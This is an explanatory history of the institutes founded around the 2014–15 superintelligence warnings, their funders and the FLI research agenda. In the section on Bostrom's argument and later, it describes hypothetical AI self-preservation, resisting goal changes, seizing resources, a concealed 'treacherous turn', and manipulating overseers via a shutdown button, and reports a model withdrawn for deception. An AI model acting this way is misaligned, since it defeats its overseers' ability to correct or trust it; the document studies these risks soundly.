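# The institutes founded around the superintelligence warnings of 2014 and 2015, and their "beneficial AI" agenda

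## The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Between April 2014 and January 2015, several famous scientists and businessmen publicly warned that machines more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Donors and researchers then turned to a handful of institutes in Boston, Cambridge, Oxford and Berkeley, some new and some several years old. These institutes adopted the common slogan "beneficial AI", meaning artificial intelligence whose effects are good for people, though each used the phrase somewhat differently.

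Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) described such a machine as having common sense and the ability to learn, reason and plan in many different domains. A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field by Cambridge researchers, uses the word more broadly, for a system that acts on the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole, which leaves open whose values they should be. The public warnings used looser terms. Hawking spoke of "full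 artificial intelligence", by which he meant anything able to match or surpass people, and Musk of "digital superintelligence".

### The bodies already at work

The worry was about half a century old by then. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass humans at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge called the idea the "singularity" and raised the possibility of human extinction.

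Three small organisations had taken up the problem before the publicity of 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in California in 2000. It originally planned to build an advanced AI itself and to make it "Friendly", Yudkowsky's term for a system that is benevolent on the whole. It later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and worked on safety instead, although Burden and colleagues could not establish when it changed course. According to the chronology in Pueyo (2018), *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, another organisation acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand in 2012, so the institute announced in January 2013 that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

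Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. AI was not its main focus at first. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an account by one of its long-serving researchers, FHI had only three salaried research staff besides the director in its first years and spent much of its effort on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. Attendees could read an early manuscript of what became *Superintelligence*, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was newly founded.

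The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. In an earlier book, *Our Final Century*, Rees had placed Vinge at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and compared the belief in a coming singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture.

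### Why the subject became news

Progress in AI had made the subject harder to dismiss. From 2012, faster hardware let researchers build much larger neural networks, computing systems loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples. This method, called deep learning, had existed in outline for decades but now worked at scale. It soon achieved high performance at recognising images and human-level play in most of a set of Atari video games.

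Large companies moved quickly into AI. Google bought DeepMind early in 2014 and created a review board for AI safety and ethics, as Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* noted that August in its introduction to an interview with Bostrom. Facebook had opened an AI laboratory, and deep learning had spread to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, according to *Worries Musk*, a web page on his October remarks, and had also invested in Vicarious, which planned to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology because he thought the outcome might be dangerous.

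### From Hawking's article to Gates's answer

The film *Transcendence*, about a scientist whose mind is transferred to a computer, prompted the first warning. It opened in April 2014, and on 19 April the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever". *The Independent* reprinted the article on 1 May with small changes, including "in history" in place of "ever".

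The four began with the potential benefits of AI, including the eradication of war, disease and poverty. They wrote that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", but that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. The risks they listed were autonomous weapons in the near term, economic dislocation in the medium term and, later on, machines that could repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had described. They thought the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared the general attitude to being told by a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades, and answering that it should call on arrival.

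The authors complained that there was little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes. They named CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation in the Boston area that Pueyo says was created in May, a month after the article. FHI quoted the passage on its site in the April wording, "small non-profit institutes"; the reprint omitted "small". Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of CSER, one of the institutes they were commending. The University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned this when its philosophy faculty announced the article.

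Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Although it was a long, abstract book from a university press, it became a New York Times bestseller, with help from Musk. At the beginning of August he told his Twitter followers that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message he hoped that humanity was "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but called that increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick 2014) dates the messages to 3 August, while other reports have 2 August, probably because of time zones.

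Musk made his most quoted remarks on 24 October 2014, in answer to an audience question about AI at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", he said, in the wording of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), and he compared AI's developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Transcripts of the answer differ slightly, but CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* agrees with Live Science on all of this. Both also include his less famous remark that he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international.

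Hawking returned to the subject in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December. Asked about the new software from Intel and the British firm SwiftKey, which learned how he wrote and suggested his next word, he said that such primitive forms of AI had proved very useful. But he warned that a full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Like Good, he argued that the machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chat program Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge for "a decently long time". Carpenter thought that full AI was only a few decades off and that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them,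 though he was betting on a good outcome.

Gates spoke last and most mildly. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) dates his question-and-answer session on Reddit to 28 January 2015. One user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", Gates replied, according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected machines to take over many jobs before they were superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought they would become a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

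### Bostrom's argument

None of these short statements explains why a very capable machine would be dangerous. Bostrom had published the core of an explanation two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His explanation does not require the machine to be conscious or malicious. "Intelligence" here means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

The argument depends on the difference between a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom's first claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A superintelligent machine might have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom added that simple goals like these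 would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values. The thesis has minor exceptions. For instance, a very unintelligent system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is right and act on it. Bostrom could have answered with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire, but he did not want the thesis to depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be brilliant at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. A critic can call such a machine irrational, but it would be no less effective. The commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) presents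 Bostrom's answer as depending mainly on a further supposition, that a machine's final goals *could* be both stable and overwhelming, which he needed only to be possible.

The orthogonality thesis alone gives no basis for predicting behaviour, since the goal might be anything. Bostrom's predictions rest on a second claim, that some intermediate aims are useful for almost every final goal. He called this instrumental convergence, building on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. A system that picks whichever action makes its goal most likely to be achieved has a reason to keep running if being switched off would make success less likely, even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would no longer pursue the present one. It also has a reason to gather energy, materials and computing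 power, which are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom presented these as tendencies with exceptions. For example, an agent might alter its own goals to win the trust of partners, or because storing a complicated goal used more resources than it was worth.

Together, the two claims imply that a badly chosen goal becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. The paperclip maker turns the Earth and its inhabitants into paperclips, and resists its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips. Limiting the goal is harder than it looks. Burden and colleagues discuss Bostrom's example of a machine that must make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It can never be certain of its count, so it always has some reason to count again and to take over more resources to do so.

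Engineers ordinarily deal with mistakes of this kind by watching the machine and correcting it. Finally, Bostrom argued that this may fail when it matters most. Suppose the goal is to please the project's sponsor. While the system is weak, the best way to do so is to behave well, but once it is strong, the best way might be to alter the sponsor's brain so that he is permanently delighted. *Superintelligence* describes a system that recognises this early and conceals its plan until nobody can resist, a scenario Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour during testing would then be no evidence of a safe goal. If an intelligence explosion made the system strong very quickly, there might also be no time to learn from a first error.

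An off switch does not solve the problem either. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues at MIRI and FHI studied a system with a shutdown button and asked how much value its designers should assign to the button being pressed. If the value is too low, the system resists shutdown, and if it is too high, the system manipulates people into pressing the button. Burden and colleagues report that an exact balance also fails, because the system then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

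In December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, tried to correct popular misconceptions about the warnings in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that the case did not assume human-level AI was near, and that both he and Bostrom expected it later than AI scientists tended to. The fear was that a system using every available resource for its task would cause human extinction as a side effect, not that a machine would suddenly "wake up" and turn on its makers. Muehlhauser cited a survey in which leading AI scientists gave an average probability of 8% to an existential catastrophe from human-level AI and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance. He granted that the technical problem might look less daunting after a few decades of research, but he wanted to start at once because the research and the international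 coordination could take decades.

Bostrom told the interviewer in *Letter from Utopia* that he had wanted *Superintelligence* to draw attention to the risk and to make enough progress on it that others could see specific research projects to take up.

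## Which institutes were founded and who paid for them

Other researchers took up such projects, and many of them already worked with Bostrom. Five new organisations followed FHI and MIRI between 2012 and 2016. Two were at Cambridge, one was a joint programme of Oxford and Cambridge, one was in the Boston area and one was at Berkeley.

### The first new bodies and FHI's growth

When Rees, Price and Tallinn announced CSER in November 2012, it had no staff, premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a progress report from about August 2013. Price asked FHI for help, and in January 2013 the two institutes applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme, "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it. While they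 waited for an answer, a donation from Tallinn paid for lectures, workshops, fundraising and part of the working time of an FHI employee, who managed CSER while keeping his job at Oxford. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* also credits the centre's start to Tallinn's gift, but describes the amount only as generous.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014, according to its *Our history*. Its founders were Tegmark, Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. FLI was not part of a university. It organised conferences and open letters and, from 2015, funded other people's research. Musk gave $10 million for the first grants in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy added to them. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari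 Tuna back Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of giving that do the most good.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists an award of $1.5 million for Bostrom to set up what became the Strategic AI Research Centre. FHI and CSER shared the centre, with Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh in charge. The technical abstract, quoted in CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long term impact*, describes planned work on the strategic implications of AI systems that exceed people "in most domains of interest", and on policies to reduce the risks. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical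 and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

FHI had little money until then. Its first patron was James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, a small part of which went to Bostrom. According to Sandberg, FHI's main sources of funding up to 2016 were Martin's school at Oxford (60%), the reinsurance company Amlin (20%) and private donors (20%). The sums he lists total roughly £4.2 million over a decade, and Amlin's share obliged FHI to study risks in the insurance business. The grants were much larger after *Superintelligence*. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from FLI's 2015 round, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the second grant being more than three times FHI's funding for its first ten years.

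### The Leverhulme Centre and the Berkeley centre

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that pays for academic research, granted Cambridge £10 million (then about $15 million) for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Price was its director and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani his deputy. It had branches at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Russell. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Cambridge humanities research centre that housed it had developed the proposal, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

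The grant was to last ten years, and its length mattered as much as its size. CSER had begun with an acting manager and a single donor, and FHI with a three-year grant. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (2015) that talented people could now expect lasting careers in the subject, and announced about ten new postdoctoral jobs. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the grant would let FHI expand its own research.

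Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) followed at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016, with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy over five years. His partners were three Berkeley colleagues and four computer scientists at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a recognised part of computer science and make it easier for students to enter the field. It also had the impression that new academic centres were a common part of successful field-building, which means funding centres, grants, meetings and careers so that a new research subject can sustain itself. It chose Russell because it knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks that concerned it.

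The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and roughly $7 million a year later. With its decision, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers. The foundation was evidently satisfied, since it renewed the grant in 2021 and more than doubled it. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, an amount updated in April 2024.

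| Institute | Founded | Host | Founders or first leaders | First large funder and sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | University of Oxford | Nick Bostrom | James Martin, £1.3 million for 2006–2012 |
| CSER | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | Jaan Tallinn, a seed donation |
| FLI | May 2014 | Independent, Boston area | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna | Elon Musk, $10 million for research grants (January 2015) |
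| Strategic AI Research Centre | July 2015 (grant) | FHI and CSER | Nick Bostrom, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | FLI, $1.5 million, from Musk and Open Philanthropy |
| CFI | December 2015 (grant) | University of Cambridge, with branches at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley | Huw Price, Zoubin Ghahramani | Leverhulme Trust, £10 million over ten years |
| CHAI | August 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Open Philanthropy, $5,555,550 over five years |

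### Were the institutes a response to the warnings?

The dates could suggest that universities founded the institutes in response to warnings from famous people, and journalists made that connection at the time. When CFI's grant became public, Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre* reminded readers of what Hawking had told the BBC a year earlier.

CSER does not fit this account, because its founders announced it about seventeen months before the first warning. To some extent, the institutes helped to produce the warnings. At least three of the four people who wrote the April 2014 article already had ties to the institutes or their leaders. Hawking had joined CSER's advisory board by the summer of 2013, Russell gave the keynote address at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford that September, and Tegmark had published a paper with Bostrom in 2005 on how likely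 a doomsday catastrophe was.

FLI is harder to classify because the institute and the article look like two projects that the same circle of people began in the same spring, either of which could have happened without the other. Tegmark co-wrote the article and co-founded the institute, and Musk, Hawking, Russell and Bostrom joined its advisory board.

Musk's funding is the clearest case of a warning that had consequences. He paid for FLI's grants about three months after his October remarks. Without him, a grant round of that size would have been unlikely in 2015, and the Strategic AI Research Centre depended on it. The growth of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) has a similar origin. When FHI announced the centre, it described its expansion as following Bostrom's bestseller. Both institutes already existed, and the warnings enlarged them.

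CFI began as a response to the Leverhulme Trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking", a phrase not specific to AI. Price and his colleagues had been looking for large academic grants since January 2013 and would probably have sent the Trust an ambitious proposal even without the publicity, but the publicity must have helped. The announcement quoted Hawking's view that human-level AI was likely to be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and reused a phrase from the April 2014 article. Ó hÉigeartaigh also presented CFI as building on FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, and thanked Musk for having "helped massively boost this field".

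The immediate cause of CHAI was Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016 to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for the year. The foundation had already talked to Russell several times about supporting his work, but they discussed a new centre in concrete terms only after that decision. Russell would not have announced a centre without substantial new money, and the foundation knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. Its published reasons for the grant were Russell's standing and the needs of the field, not anything Hawking or Musk had said. Still, it had shared the cost of FLI's grants with Musk the year before, so its interest had developed alongside the public campaign. It is impossible to tell whether it would have made the same decision without the campaign.

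The warnings mainly led to Musk's gift and the work it paid for. They also made CFI and CHAI easier to fund, because the subject had recently sounded eccentric, but the people who asked for that money had been interested in it before the warnings.

### One circle of people

The same few people founded or worked for several of the institutes. Bostrom directed FHI, helped to lead CSER's first big grant application, ran the Strategic AI Research Centre with Ó hÉigeartaigh and headed CFI's Oxford branch. Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI. Price helped to found CSER and then directed CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked for FHI and CSER and on the CFI proposal. When he announced CFI on FLI's website, he also mentioned vacancies at FHI, CSER and MIRI.

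Funding came through the same connections. In 2016 Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years. The Leverhulme money was about a tenth of the Trust's grant for CFI, and was presumably the Berkeley branch's share. He also had about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military. It was the only one of his listed sources outside the circle.

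These connections explain how a handful of researchers could set up several centres in four years. They also mean that if FHI, CSER, CFI and FLI all called the long-term risks of AI a serious problem, their agreement amounted to far fewer than four independent judgements.

### The closure of FHI and the survival of the others

FHI, the largest of the institutes in 2015, closed on 16 April 2024. It reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic and had by then outgrown the philosophy faculty that housed it. From 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring and fundraising, apart from brief exceptions, and much of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy remained unspent. FHI's biggest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining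 contracts.

Former FHI staff blame bureaucracy for the institute's closure. In their closing statement, they described "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. Sandberg recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it, which led an administrator to propose the "Oxford" as a unit of work. Oxford has said very little about the closure. According to Ough's 2025 book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, which has a chapter on FHI, the university said in a statement that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

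Some insiders thought the institute had contributed to its own end. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political environment. She also thought much of FHI's research was of low quality.

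Two scandals came near the end of FHI. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency company of Sam Bankman-Fried, a large donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in fraud. FHI staff had been among those who travelled to the Bahamas while he planned his giving. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had written that black people were "more stupid than whites" and had used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university denied that the email had anything to do with the closure. The timing partly supports this, since the hiring freeze had begun more than two years before the email became public. The scandals may have made FHI harder to rescue, but they cannot have started the dispute. Most of the available testimony about who was more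 at fault comes from FHI's side. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough.

The other institutes have survived. FLI has more than 20 full-time staff in the United States and Europe, and CSER and CFI are both still at Cambridge. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, CSER had received over $200,000 by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money.

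The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to CHAI's tenth annual workshop in 2026. CHAI's five-year grant from 2021 is now ending. Russell remains its best-known voice and is no less worried about AI. When OpenAI scrapped a planned model that autumn because tests showed it was deceptive, he said "I think it's about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

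### After the warnings of 2023

A second wave of warnings followed the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking developers to pause training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. This time governments founded institutes themselves. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and other countries followed. Canada planned to spend C$50 million on one as part of a C$2.4 billion AI package, as Evertiq's *Canada commits CAD 2.4bn to grow its AI sector* reported. Of that package, C$2 billion was for computing power and infrastructure for the country's researchers and companies.

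The nearest successor to the older institutes is LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning and the most-cited computer scientist in the world. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) traces it to early 2023, when Bengio tried ChatGPT and was alarmed by how fast AI was progressing. He was the lead signatory of the pause letter, but the companies did not pause. In the spring of 2024 he began the work that became LawZero, which opened in June 2025. The phrase "in response" fits LawZero better than any institute founded between 2012 and 2016, although Bengio was responding to a product he had used himself.

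LawZero also differs from FHI and CSER because it is building an AI system, while they studied what might happen if others built advanced AI. The system, called Scientist AI, is meant to judge whether statements are true and to have no goals of its own, not even to keep running. It would first be used as a guardrail attached to other companies' models, and the staff talk of products that customers would buy.

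LawZero's first money came from familiar donors. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported nearly $30 million from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, FLI and Schmidt Sciences, when LawZero had 15 researchers. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff, and the Gates Foundation was among its backers. In September Canada and Germany promised much more. Press reports put the sum at C$300 million, but LawZero's announcement (2026) says "up to" that amount. Even a good part of it would far exceed the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year grant to CFI. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to avoid pressure from markets and governments, but the largest funders it has announced are now two governments.

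## The Future of Life Institute's case for research on robust and beneficial AI

FLI was the first to spell out in detail what the slogan "beneficial AI" meant. In the first half of 2015 it held a conference, published an open letter with a list of research problems attached, and chose 37 teams to work on them. Nearly everyone who worked for it at the time was an unpaid volunteer.

### The argument for changing the aim of AI research

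The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based its case more on AI's success than on its dangers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, its open letter of January 2015, observed that speech recognition, image classification and other techniques were moving from the laboratory into products. Once a technique earns money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, so companies invest more and the technique improves further. The signatories thought the potential benefits were huge, because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence.

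The signatories wrote that the field had until then concentrated on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". A route-planning method, for example, works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car, and AI researchers had mostly left the purpose to the user. The signatories wanted the field to also study how to make AI "robust and beneficial", a requirement they summarized as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

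The letter was accompanied by a paper with almost the same title, written by Russell, Daniel Dewey (a researcher at FHI) and Tegmark. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) explained that "beneficial" meant good for society and "robust" meant that people could count on the benefits. A system can have one quality without the other. It might do exactly what its owner wants and harm everyone else, or serve a good purpose unreliably. The "we" in FLI's sentence covers both the owner and society, and leaves open whose wishes should prevail when they conflict.

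Nobody in 2015 knew how to build a machine that could match people at most tasks, but Tegmark argued for starting the research anyway. People had learned to handle fire by making mistakes, he wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), but planning ahead was a better strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They thought few researchers would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible, given how badly experts had done with such predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal had called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

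The insurance argument is strong because even a reader who thinks superintelligence unlikely can accept a modest budget for studying it. But while a homeowner knows that the policy will pay out, nobody in 2015 knew whether research done then would help with machines that might be decades away and built quite differently. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains the foundation's own contribution, says the most significant risk is that the research might not turn out to be useful.

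### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, and 79 people took part. FLI invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Although FLI was worried about AI developers, it worked with them from the beginning. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), five of the eleven people who planned the scientific programme worked for companies: the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

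Only one of the four long sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about superintelligence. The speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman, with Vinge and Yudkowsky on the panel. The other sessions dealt with the economy, with how and when researchers might create human-level AI, and with law and ethics. Tegmark later wrote in *Life 3.0*, as quoted by SuperSummary, that the goal was to shift the conversation "from worrying to working". He wanted people to stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on projects that could start right away.

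The open letter was public by 11 January, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it. By the end of the year it had more than 8,600 signatures. The signatories included Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, as expected, but also the leading deep learning researchers Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The letter does not mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. It refers only to "potential pitfalls", which only the attached paper explains.

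### The research agenda

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the paper with comments from many people, including Hassabis, Horvitz and Muehlhauser. The first part covers short-term priorities and is slightly longer than the second, which covers long-term ones.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins with economics. It calls for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and for studies of policies such as a basic income. It also calls for research into what makes a society flourish when many of its members do not need to work. Examples range from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of present-day Qatar, but according to the paper, unemployment is not the same as leisure and often brings isolation and self-doubt. Ordinary measures such as income per head might also misrepresent a heavily automated economy.

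On law and ethics, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" asks who should be liable for the actions of autonomous machines. It says that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It asks how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive property damage. It also asks whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law and, if governments wanted to ban them, whether anyone could define "autonomy" precisely enough to enforce the ban.

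The rest of the short-term part is about robustness, which the authors divided into four problems: verification, validity, security and control.

**Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, which the paper summarised as "Did I build the system right?" The paper's best example was seL4, the core of an operating system, which its makers had checked mathematically against a formal specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. Such a check proves a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a robot, φ is hard to write down because the designers know only in part the world in which it acts, whereas ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings are fully known. A system that learns may also change its behaviour after its designers have finished work on it.

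**Validity** is the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof doesn't help if φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. Suppose a designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container. It will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check the requirement against.

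**Security** means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggests that verified software could remove many flaws like the Heartbleed bug of 2014, a small programming error in widely used encryption software. Verification could not remove every flaw, since a proof is only as good as its assumptions. The paper also says that attackers will probably use AI.

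**Control** concerns whether people can correct a system after the other safeguards have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The near-term example was the handover between a self-driving car and its driver, in which the car has to detect that it needs help and the driver has to be ready to give it.

The long-term part returns to the same four problems for machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself. To be sure a new version is safe, the old version would have to trust the reasoning of a system at least as strong as itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to the obvious proof, because a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write out everything people care about. The paper points out that programmers could not turn even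 a body of law into a formal goal, since legislators expect judges to interpret laws flexibly. For security, it proposes "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet trust. The long-term control problem is the one Soares and his colleagues studied with their shutdown button.

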